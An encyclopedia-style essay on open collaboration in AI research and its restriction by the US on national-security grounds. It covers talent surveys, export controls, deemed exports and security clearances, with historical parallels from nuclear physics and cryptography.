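# Open collaboration in frontier AI research and its restriction on national security grounds

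## Open AI research and the ways a state can restrict it

In open collaboration on AI research, results, code and places on teams are available to people of any nationality without government approval. Between about 2012 and 2018, most of the field's leading groups came close to this. They posted their papers for free, gave away much of their software and hired good researchers from any country. Since then, governments, especially those of the United States and China, have started to treat AI as a strategic technology, and the companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) have started to guard them. Access to people, papers and models now depends more often on a person's nationality, employer or background check.

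Some restrictions on AI research lasted only days or weeks, and plenty of the research is still free for anyone to read. Physicists faced similar limits in the 1940s and cryptographers in the 1970s, and some of the rules that now affect AI date from those disputes.

### The open years, 2012–2018

The boom began in 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a yearly image-recognition contest, by a wide margin. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the network. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu wanted people who could build such networks. There were few of them, mostly from universities, and they wanted to keep publishing, so the companies let them. Teams posted their papers on arXiv, a free server for preprints, which are papers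 made public before a journal or conference has reviewed them. They often released their code too. Google gave away TensorFlow, its software for building networks, in 2015, and Facebook did the same with PyTorch a little over a year later.

The companies also put laboratories where researchers lived. Google owned DeepMind in London, Facebook opened a laboratory in Paris in 2015, Baidu ran one in Silicon Valley, and Microsoft had run one in Beijing since 1998.

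That Beijing laboratory, Microsoft Research Asia, produced one of the most widely used ideas of the decade. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) addressed a problem with deep neural networks. Past a certain depth, extra layers made a network worse even on the examples it had trained on, although they should have helped. The solution was to add the input of each block of layers to its output, so that a block that receives x passes on F(x) + x, where F(x) is what the block computes. A block with nothing useful to add only has to learn F(x) = 0 to pass x on unchanged. He, Zhang and colleagues used this method to train networks 152 layers deep, eight times the depth of an earlier standard design. Several such networks combined had an error rate of 3.57 per cent on ImageNet's test set and won the 2015 contest.

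The team also put the trained weights online for anyone to download. The paper lists its four authors' employer only as Microsoft Research, but The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, a student opinion piece that dismisses most Chinese AI work of the period, credits the work to the company's outpost in China. Some of the expertise stayed there. Zhang (2025), a trade-press report, placed one author at the Chinese AI company Megvii and another at the Chinese carmaker NIO. An American company therefore paid for research that was done at a laboratory in Beijing and widely used. The case can be cited both by people who regret the openness of those years and by people who miss it.

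The Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and nearly every later language model, came out of Google's California offices two years later. Earlier systems processed a sentence one word at a time. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues described a network in which each word draws on all the others at once, through a mechanism called attention. This design suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

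"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar came from India, Llion Jones from Wales, Illia Polosukhin from Ukraine, Łukasz Kaiser from Poland and Aidan Gomez from a farming village in Ontario. Only Noam Shazeer and Jakob Uszkoreit were born in the United States, and Uszkoreit only because his German father was working at a research institute in California; the family later returned to Germany. Gomez was still an undergraduate. Open publication led directly to his internship, which he got by writing to Google researchers whose papers he had read.

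Google then made the method public. Uszkoreit (2017) explained it in *Transformer*, a post on the company's blog that August. Google also released code for training it, and the team presented it in December at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Google filed for patents, but mainly as a defence against other companies' patents. OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, built its first GPT model on the design within about a year.

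In April 2018, many AI researchers showed their support for free access to research by pledging to boycott *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal that the publisher of *Nature* had announced. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, organised a statement whose signatories promised not to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit it. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) dates its release to a Saturday evening. By the Monday, more than 2,000 people from universities and industry had signed, according to The Register's *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic journal* (2018). They had in mind a precedent from 2001, when the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned together and founded a free one. In a reply printed in Talking Machines' *Statements on Statements*, the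 publisher said that open access accounted for only a small share of the world's research output and that demand for subscription journals remained high.

However, the boycott is weak evidence of how the signatories would have responded to restrictions based on nationality, because they were objecting to fees for readers and authors, and nobody at the time was proposing to keep papers from Chinese readers. The norm also did not cover everything a company had. Google published the Transformer but kept its search index, its users' data and its computing power to itself.

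### Where the researchers came from

The best evidence on nationality comes from a series of counts of NeurIPS authors begun by MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that studied China's economy until it closed in 2025. The first count, MacroPolo (2019), covered the 2018 conference and found that Chinese-born researchers accounted for roughly 9 per cent of the most elite work and a much larger share of the tier below. Most Chinese AI researchers in that analysis lived outside China, a finding that MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* presented as a brain drain.

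MacroPolo then turned the count into a regular survey, the Global AI Talent Tracker. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, staff drew a random sample of accepted papers, looked up every author on LinkedIn and personal websites, and recorded where each had earned a first degree, attended graduate school and currently worked. They used the country of the first degree as a proxy for country of origin. The 2022 sample of 186 papers had a margin of error of 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and a larger one for any subgroup. After MacroPolo closed, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, took over the survey. Its *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from September 2026, is the newest comparable count. It used AI tools to process more than 10,000 authors, about 40 per cent of everyone with a paper at the 2025 conference.

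| Conference | Authors sampled | First degree in China | Working in the US | Working in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | 675 | 29% | 59% | 11% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 867 | 47% | 42% | 28% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | over 10,000 | 57% | 34% | 41% |

The work shares for 2019 and 2022 come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and the 2022 origin figure comes from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The Carnegie Endowment's own baseline for 2022 puts 46 per cent of authors in the United States, compared with Sheehan and Zhuang's 42 per cent. That difference is within the original margin of error, but the change from 2019 to 2025 is far too large for sampling error to explain.

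The shift is harder to interpret, because the figures count people who publish at one conference, and the American companies at the frontier began publishing less in about 2019. Google was the top-ranked institution in 2022 and Peking University in 2025. Chinese universities certainly improved in those years, but a company that stops submitting papers also falls in the ranking, and the counts can't separate the two effects. The 2019 figures are probably a more reliable guide than the later ones to who builds frontier models inside companies.

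Of the sampled researchers at American institutions in 2019, 31 per cent had taken their first degree in the United States, 27 per cent in China, and 11 per cent each in India and Europe, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. IFP, a Washington think tank, traced the immigrant founders of leading American AI firms to 25 countries. OpenAI's founders include people born in South Africa, the Soviet Union and Poland. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that the first 11 researchers Meta named to its Superintelligence Lab, in June 2025, were all immigrants, and that seven were born in China.

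Joint papers connected American and Chinese researchers, as did employment. Metz and Tan cite a study by the research-tracking company alphaXiv, which found that researchers from the two countries had worked together more often since 2018 than those from any other pair of countries. Microsoft shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 prominent papers, and Meta on 28. Immigrants played a large part in this collaboration. *Voices of Innovation*, a study of leading AI researchers in the United States by Georgetown University's CSET, found that those born or educated abroad had an international collaboration rate of 50 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the rest.

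The central disagreement behind most of the later restrictions is whether the United States gained or lost by this. Those who say it gained point to the researchers who stayed. Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who then worked at American institutions, Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 still did six years later, while ten had gone to Chinese employers. But a headcount gives everyone equal weight, and one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. The argument also depends on new people continuing to arrive. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, with a drop of 80 per cent in the latest year alone, which implies a fall of a little under half over the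 earlier years. The Carnegie Endowment found 69 per cent of Chinese-origin authors working in China in 2025, up from 57 per cent in 2022.

None of these surveys records citizenship. A woman who earned her first degree in Beijing, moved to California and became a US citizen in 2015 counts as Chinese-origin in all of them. But American law, which determines who may see which research, would treat her as an American for almost every purpose.

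### What a state can restrict, and with which tools

**Publication.** Of the activities discussed here, publication is the hardest for the US government to restrict. A state can stop a paper through classification, in which an authorised official marks information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its release could do. The US government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which includes work under a secret contract. With narrow exceptions, such as the design of nuclear weapons, it cannot classify a paper that a company's staff write on the company's own money. Such papers are also exempt from export law under the fundamental research exclusion, which covers research that is meant for open publication and done without accepting secrecy restrictions.

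**Artefacts.** Code, model weights and technical know-how are easier to restrict. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology that need a licence for export to certain countries. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a protected refugee. A conversation can count as a release of the technology, and so can a glance at a screen that reveals how it works.

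The Bureau can also write to a single company and require it to get a licence for a named item. On 12 June 2026, it told the AI company Anthropic that two of its models needed a licence for every destination and for every foreign person, including those inside the United States. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off all of them, as well as its own foreign staff, until the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

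Some export rules depend on who receives the export. The Entity List names organisations, many of them Chinese companies and universities, to which American exports need a licence that the Bureau will often refuse. An American may still write a paper with a professor at a listed university, so long as they exchange nothing subject to the export rules. An access list instead names those who are allowed to use a model. A company or government withholds the model from everyone except the people or organisations on the list, whatever their nationality.

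**People.** A government can keep a researcher out by refusing a visa, which consular officers may do if they believe the applicant is coming to take sensitive technology home. An employer who petitions for a skilled worker's H-1B visa must also certify whether the job will expose that person to technology that needs an export licence. Once someone is employed in the country, the state's main tool is the security clearance, a decision that a person may see classified information. Credentialing is a looser check of identity, employer or background that companies can do themselves, and there is no general standard for it. Homeland Security News Wire argues that foreign staff at AI companies should be vetted under a published, risk-based framework rather than shut out.

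**Conferences.** A state can restrict conferences through visas and sanctions law. Americans may not do business with any person or organisation on the US Treasury's list of "specially designated nationals" (the SDN list). This goes much further than the Entity List, because it covers services and payments as well as goods and technology. An American conference organiser has to consider whether taking a registration fee from a sanctioned organisation, or reviewing its staff's papers, counts as doing business. Pressure can also come from the Chinese side. During a dispute over NeurIPS in 2026, a Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit papers because they feared that doing so would look "politically incorrect" in China and hurt their careers (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026).

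### How a clearance works

A person can get a security clearance in the United States only if a federal agency, or a company with a classified contract, sponsors them for a job that requires one. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use. Investigators, in most cases from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check fingerprints and records, and for Top Secret they also interview the candidate and people who know them. An adjudicator then weighs the file against thirteen guidelines, including allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and money troubles. Approval makes the person eligible for access, but to see a given document they must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know its contents. Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue for as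 long as the clearance lasts.

A 1995 executive order limits eligibility for access to classified information to US citizens. The reasoning is that a citizen of another country may owe that country loyalty or obedience, and that American investigators cannot easily check a person's life abroad. However, an agency with a compelling need for a non-citizen's special expertise may grant that person limited access for one project. The access may not go beyond what the United States would release to the person's own government, and investigators must be able to examine the last ten years of the person's life.

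US citizenship doesn't guarantee a security clearance either. Under the guideline on foreign influence, an adjudicator will ask a naturalised American about parents in Shanghai, and may refuse the clearance because of them. AI has many immigrants, so the question must come up a lot, though nobody seems to have counted how often it leads to refusal.

### Three colleagues

Suppose three people share an office at an AI laboratory in San Francisco. Ellen is a US citizen, Ravi is an Indian citizen with a green card, and Lin is a Chinese citizen on an H-1B work visa.

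All three may read any preprint. Lin's former supervisor in China may too, even if his university is on the Entity List, because the export rules don't cover published research, whoever reads it.

Now the laboratory takes on a project with source code that may not go to China without a licence, perhaps software for designing advanced chips. Ellen can open it, and so can Ravi, since a green-card holder is not a foreign person. If Lin opens it, the law treats the laboratory as having exported it to China. The laboratory must first apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence and, until it has an answer, keep Lin out of the repository and any meeting where someone might show the code. Whoever releases the code is responsible for complying, and a wilful breach can carry up to twenty years in prison, so a cautious employer will keep Lin further from the code than the law requires.

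The rule covers source code but not the compiled program, so Lin may be free to run a program without being allowed to see its source code. Lin can see the code from the day Lin's green card arrives. A model can also reveal controlled information itself. Homeland Security News Wire points out that testing whether an unreleased model will help with biological weapons or hacking could reveal such information to whoever runs the test, so letting Lin run it is risky even when no rule covers the model.

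Then a federal agency offers the laboratory classified work. Ellen can get a clearance if the agency or the laboratory sponsors her and the investigation finds nothing serious. Ravi can't get a clearance, but at best he might get limited access to one project, up to the level that the United States would share with India. Lin could in theory ask for the same exception, but the United States shares almost no classified information with China, so the exception would give Lin access to almost nothing.

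Export law treats Ravi like Ellen, but clearance law treats him like Lin. His employer can't apply the stricter rule everywhere to be safe, because immigration law forbids most employers from preferring citizens to green-card holders unless a law, a regulation or a government contract requires it. If a laboratory moved its best work from preprints to controlled code, Lin would have to leave the job, and if the work then moved to a classified project, Ravi would have to leave too, with only Ellen remaining.

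## Nuclear physics, cryptography and the American rule on open research, 1939–1999

The rules that divide Ellen, Ravi and Lin are older than modern AI. The clearance system for scientists grew out of the atomic bomb project of the 1940s. The exemption that lets all three read any preprint was largely settled in 1985, when the Reagan administration resolved a dispute with American universities about Soviet access to their research. Between these two developments, the US government tried to apply arms-export law to the mathematics of cryptography, and mostly failed. But scientists were the first to propose secrecy, before any government had asked them to.

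### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

In January 1939 physicists in New York heard that chemists in Berlin had split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, saw that if each split released new neutrons, those could split more atoms in a chain reaction. The reaction grows if the average number of neutrons released per split, multiplied by the chance that each one splits another atom, is above 1. If each split releases two neutrons, more than half of them must split another atom for the reaction to grow, but if it releases three and a half, less than a third is enough. The number of neutrons per split was therefore worth keeping secret, because it helped show how feasible a chain reaction was.

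Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed Szilard's next steps from letters and interviews. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, later Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group. He suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. He had already proposed the idea to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission, as the splitting was called, but not secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed that the physicists in New York had dropped the plan. In March they announced in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

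The Columbia physicists had measured the same thing. On 15 March German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, again pressed Fermi not to publish. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the Columbia papers.

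Szilard's friends cabled a more careful plan to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals to establish a dated claim to their discoveries, but the editors would delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers.

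Joliot refused within about a week. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he couldn't imagine everyone keeping to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. If others broke it, he would lose credit for his discoveries and perhaps funding for nuclear power, which he expected long before any bomb. He also doubted that physicists could keep privately circulated papers out of Germany. In his cable he complained that American newspapers already had the Washington group's results. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American account of the bomb project, instead blamed the refusal on a letter that one group had sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. Weart's version is probably better, because he had the cables and interviews with Joliot's collaborators.

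On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Germans wrote to their education ministry and war office, a British physicist warned his government, and official research began in both countries. Weart thought Szilard had very nearly succeeded. That may overstate how close he came, since his plan left out Germany, where fission had been discovered. Still, few laboratories could do the neutron measurement, and a delay of some months in 1939 might have mattered.

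### Physicists screen the journals

After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked a government committee on uranium to address the American publications. In April 1940 an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Young physicists needed publications to establish their reputations, so Szilard proposed a fund to compensate those who withheld their work. He had already withheld a paper of his own on reactor design, and he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

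The most valuable secret was Anderson and Fermi's finding, in the spring of 1940, that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding the result, but he kept it quiet after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him to. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

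The physicists failed to hold back other papers. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter by two Berkeley researchers on the first step in turning uranium into plutonium, which can be used in bombs. The two hadn't seen the connection to bombs. Louis Turner of Princeton had worked out most of it, and had just agreed, at Szilard's request, to delay his own paper.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found a method that worked. He used his seat on a committee of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, to write to journal editors. They sent him any doubtful paper on fission, he circulated it by post among a small group of physicists, and he told the editor whether to print it. Breit promised authors eventual publication, with the original date. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April and Weart to around the beginning of June, but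 they agree that the scheme was voluntary. Within weeks the group had complete control over what Americans published on fission, and a parent committee covered other fields of military interest. Soon almost no papers needed review, because most American physicists had gone into war work.

An attentive reader can detect censorship, as the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov did when he noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that there was a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the bomb, told the story in The New York Review of Books in 1995, in a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet programme. He doubted that the letter would have made much difference by itself, because Soviet intelligence had obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible.

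### Who got into the Manhattan Project

In early 1942 the leaders of the American programme decided to hand it to the Army, partly because they thought the Army was best able to keep it secret, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a history of the project's counterintelligence. General Leslie Groves, who took command that September, divided the work into compartments so people learned only what they needed for their jobs. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, wanted his scientists to talk freely. Groves allowed this inside the laboratory, but in return he isolated it from the rest of the project. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Bringing Fermi in on the Bomb (1943)* that information could go into Los Alamos but generally wasn't supposed to leave.

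Fermi waited years for full access because he remained an Italian citizen until 1944. In 1940 Vannevar Bush, who was organising American war research, gave him no information while awaiting the Army's opinion. In the summer of 1941 Fermi and Szilard still needed 90-day permits to travel inside the United States, and Fermi's listed five places. Bush obtained full clearance for him only in late 1942. Wellerstein notes that Bush used Fermi's case, among others, to argue that the project needed its own security system, because the Army and Navy balked at clearing people like him. Groves then gave Fermi a bodyguard and forbade him to fly.

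Szilard fared worse than Fermi. He had argued harder for secrecy than any other physicist, yet he was among those the Army trusted least. In August 1940 Army Intelligence reported on both men and advised against giving either of them secret work. Byers's *Fermi and Szilard* (2002) is critical of the investigators' competence. The Army watched Szilard throughout the war and never cleared him for Los Alamos. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department history, Groves drafted a letter in 1942 proposing to intern him, but it was never sent. In June 1943 Groves admitted that the surveillance had found nothing but ordered it to continue.

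Security vetting failed to stop Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. The British interned him after war broke out, then released him and recruited him for their own bomb project in 1941. By the end of that year he was spying for the Soviet Union. *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians, confirms that he had a security clearance. He went to the Manhattan Project with a British team in 1943, and Groves accepted Britain's assurance that its people had been cleared. After the war, Fuchs worked at Britain's nuclear research centre at Harwell. While he was there, MI5, the domestic security service, looked into his past, including the old reports of communist activity, and found nothing incriminating. American codebreakers eventually exposed him by reading Soviet messages, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. In 1950 a court sentenced him to fourteen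 years in prison.

A rule excluding foreign-born scientists would have kept out Fuchs, but also Fermi, Teller, Hans Bethe and Eugene Wigner, and Wellerstein doubts that the project would have worked without them. It would have missed Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who were both born in New York and also passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. A better investigation of Fuchs might have caught him, since there were reports about his politics, which were much more informative than his nationality.

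### The Atomic Energy Act and Britain's exclusion

After the war, Congress made the secrecy permanent. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created a category called "restricted data". It included all data on making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material to generate power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Other information becomes classified only when an official marks it secret, but restricted data is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

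The government has rarely tried to enforce this doctrine against an outsider. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together without access to secret documents. The government dropped the case when another publication printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine is constitutional.

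The Act made no exception for allies, so British scientists who had helped design the bomb lost access to the programme. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 to combine their bomb programmes, and in 1944 to continue full collaboration after the war. Both agreements were secret, and most members of Congress who voted for the Act did not know about them. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the arrest of a British physicist connected to it, had also made Congress less willing to share.

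Britain built its own bomb and tested it off Australia in October 1952. Its scientists remembered plenty from Los Alamos but had to repeat some work that the Americans had already done. The two countries were discussing closer cooperation when Fuchs was arrested in 1950, and the scandal set the talks back for years. Congress amended the law in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. The amendment allowed the fullest exchange only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons by itself, and only Britain qualified. After twelve years of exclusion, Britain regained access largely because it had shown that it could build nuclear weapons without American help.

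### Cryptography: the letter, the review and the lawsuit

Cryptography had long been mostly the work of governments. In the United States it was done mainly by the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes codes for the government and breaks those of other countries. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. A year later three researchers at MIT turned the idea into a practical system, called RSA after their initials. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers to get n, publishes n and a number e, and keeps a third number, d, private. The sender turns a message m into the remainder of mᵉ divided by n. The receiver raises that remainder to the power d and divides by n again, and the new remainder is m. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published numbers, but finding d without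 knowing the two primes appears to be impractical when they are large enough. Ordinary people might therefore soon have codes that the NSA could not break.

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that published much of this research. He warned that publishing papers on cryptography, or presenting them with foreigners in the audience, could break arms export rules. Meyer gave a home address and did not mention that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee later accepted that.

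The letter had no legal force, but it scared people. The IEEE told authors that obeying the law was their responsibility. For some months, MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper to people who had asked for it. Two of Hellman's students were due to speak at a conference at Cornell that October. A Stanford lawyer thought they would be in a weaker position than a professor if the government prosecuted, so Hellman read their papers himself while the students stood beside him. In 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers advised the White House that requiring a licence for such papers would probably be unconstitutional.

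The NSA then tried persuasion, and its director, Bobby Ray Inman, asked for talks with academics. In February 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that researchers voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask them to change or withhold material, but they could refuse. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented. In 1978 the government had put a secrecy order on his patent application for an encryption device, then lifted it after protests. Some researchers sent in their papers and others ignored the arrangement, which faded as the field grew.

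Breit's committee had also been voluntary, but physicists complied with it. They were reviewing one another's work in 1940, and hardly any of them wanted Germany to have a bomb. Cryptographers in 1981, by contrast, were asked to trust an agency that had an interest in civilians using weak codes. Many also believed that publication made civilian systems safer, because other researchers could find the flaws.

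In January 1987 the US patent office, at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on a method for proving one's identity without revealing a password. The three inventors were Israelis working in Israel, and they had already presented the method at public talks. The order in effect forbade foreigners to disclose their own invention to other foreigners. The government withdrew the order within days.

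Daniel Bernstein's case came closest to settling the law. As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, he wrote Snuffle, a short program that used a hash function to encrypt messages. Hash functions, which scramble data into short fingerprints, were not subject to export controls, but Bernstein's few extra lines produced a program that was. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish his paper and source code, and it told him that he needed an arms-export licence. In 1994 the department allowed another man to export a book containing encryption code but refused him a licence for a disk with the same code.

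Bernstein sued in 1995. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech, because programmers use it to express ideas to one another, and then that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on publication. The government moved encryption from the arms rules to the Commerce Department's rules and continued to fight the case. In May 1999 an appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one, because the rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision, and didn't let a refused applicant go to court. That September the court withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people post encryption source code freely if they notified the government. Bernstein could publish, but the rehearing never produced a ruling, so the case set no binding precedent against licensing source code.

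### San Diego, the Corson report and the 1985 directive

Universities also quarrelled with Washington over foreigners in their laboratories and at their conferences. In 1976 a Defense Department panel led by J. Fred Bucy, a Texas Instruments executive, argued that the United States should worry less about selling finished products to the Soviet Union and more about giving away the know-how to make them. Visitors and lectures could pass on that know-how, so officials began to look at them too. In 1980 the Commerce Department told the organisers of a small California meeting on computer memory that letting some foreigners attend might require an export licence, and the organisers withdrew invitations to people from the Soviet bloc.

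The case that academics remembered came two years later, in August 1982, when the Defense Department objected to papers that its own contractors and grant holders were about to present at an optics conference in San Diego. The papers were unclassified, but Soviet scientists were expected to attend. Authors withdrew more than a hundred of the several hundred papers on the programme. Some did so on their own initiative because they weren't sure what the rules were.

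A National Academy of Sciences panel, partly funded by the Defense Department, was already studying the problem. Its chair was Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. In its report that September, the panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but only a small part of it through universities and open scientific communication. It argued that staying ahead would protect America better than secrecy.

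The Corson panel did accept some controls. It wanted most research to be open and a little of it classified, and it described a narrow grey area between the two. Research would fall into the grey area if it met four conditions:

- the technology was developing fast, with a short path from basic science to use
- it had direct military uses, or had both civil and military uses and involved production techniques
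- the Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term
- the United States was the only source, or the other sources kept equally good control

For such research, the panel would have allowed government contracts to bar nationals of certain countries and to give the sponsor a limited time to review papers before publication.

On 21 September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Its central rule is that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The directive did not adopt the grey area. If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research at a university, college or laboratory, the agency must classify it, and must decide whether to do so before awarding the money.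 Unclassified research stays free of restrictions, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, in *Physics Today*, welcomed the directive as a milestone after nearly a decade of debate. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was more critical and pointed to a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The exception for statutes is certainly large, since export control rests on statutes. Agencies also needed reminding of the policy, and UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to collaboration between universities and companies, cites a May 2010 Defense Department memorandum intended to stop the department from restricting fundamental research.

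The directive applies only to federally funded fundamental research, which it defines by contrast with "proprietary research" and industrial development, whose results organisations ordinarily keep to themselves. It has therefore never protected a company's unpublished methods.

### How the exclusion works now

The Commerce Department's export rules contain their own version, which also covers company-funded research. Under section 734.8 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, technology or software is outside the export rules if it results from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish it. Most of the section's present wording comes from a 2016 revision. *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the text as of January 2025.

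Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". It counts as intended for publication only to the extent that the researchers are free to publish it without restriction. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research meant for publication qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it.

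Some reviews don't affect the exclusion. A company may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, and a sponsor may check that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal confidential information it gave the researchers. Researchers may also voluntarily submit a paper to the US government, as cryptographers did after 1981, and keep the exclusion if they follow the outcome. The text contains no such exception for a company that checks whether its staff's papers would help a competitor, and staff are not free to publish if managers can stop publication for that reason.

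The exclusion also covers only the results of research. SLAC's *Fundamental Research* warns staff at the Stanford physics laboratory that controlled technology used in the research stays controlled, so a researcher writing an open paper may still need a licence to show a foreign colleague the restricted software used for it. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* tells its scientists that they lose the protection if they accept limits on publication or on the citizenship of team members. A laboratory that agrees to keep Chinese researchers off a project as a precaution may therefore bring the project under the export rules.

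Publication doesn't always exempt material from the export rules. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) keeps some published encryption software under those rules unless it meets certain conditions, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) does the same for posted design files that a machine can use to produce a gun. Both exceptions cover files that a computer or machine can use directly, and a future administration could try to write a third for AI.

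The most important sentence for AI companies is in a note to the first paragraph. Once a company decides to keep results "restricted or proprietary", those results become subject to the export rules, provided the rules otherwise cover them. Suppose Lin, the Chinese engineer on a work visa, helps develop a new way of training models. Lin can work on all of it while the company plans to publish the method. If the company then decides the method is too valuable to give away, the exclusion no longer applies, even though the method and the people who know it are the same.

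Lin doesn't have to leave the room that afternoon. Technology can be subject to the rules without needing a licence, and much ordinary software know-how needs none, even for China. But the government could now make showing the method to Lin a deemed export that needs a licence, either by putting the method on its control list or by sending the company a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Publishing the paper while keeping the code and weights secret gives only partial protection, because the exclusion covers only what the company intends to publish.

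### How far the comparisons with AI go

The 1939 episode most closely resembles AI in how the agreement failed. Joliot feared that others would publish first and take the credit and the money, and an AI company has the same reason to doubt a pact among laboratories. Fermi's carbon result also has a plausible counterpart in AI, since news that a training method works can save a rival months of failed experiments. Like Flerov, an observer today could look for the kinds of papers that a company has stopped publishing.

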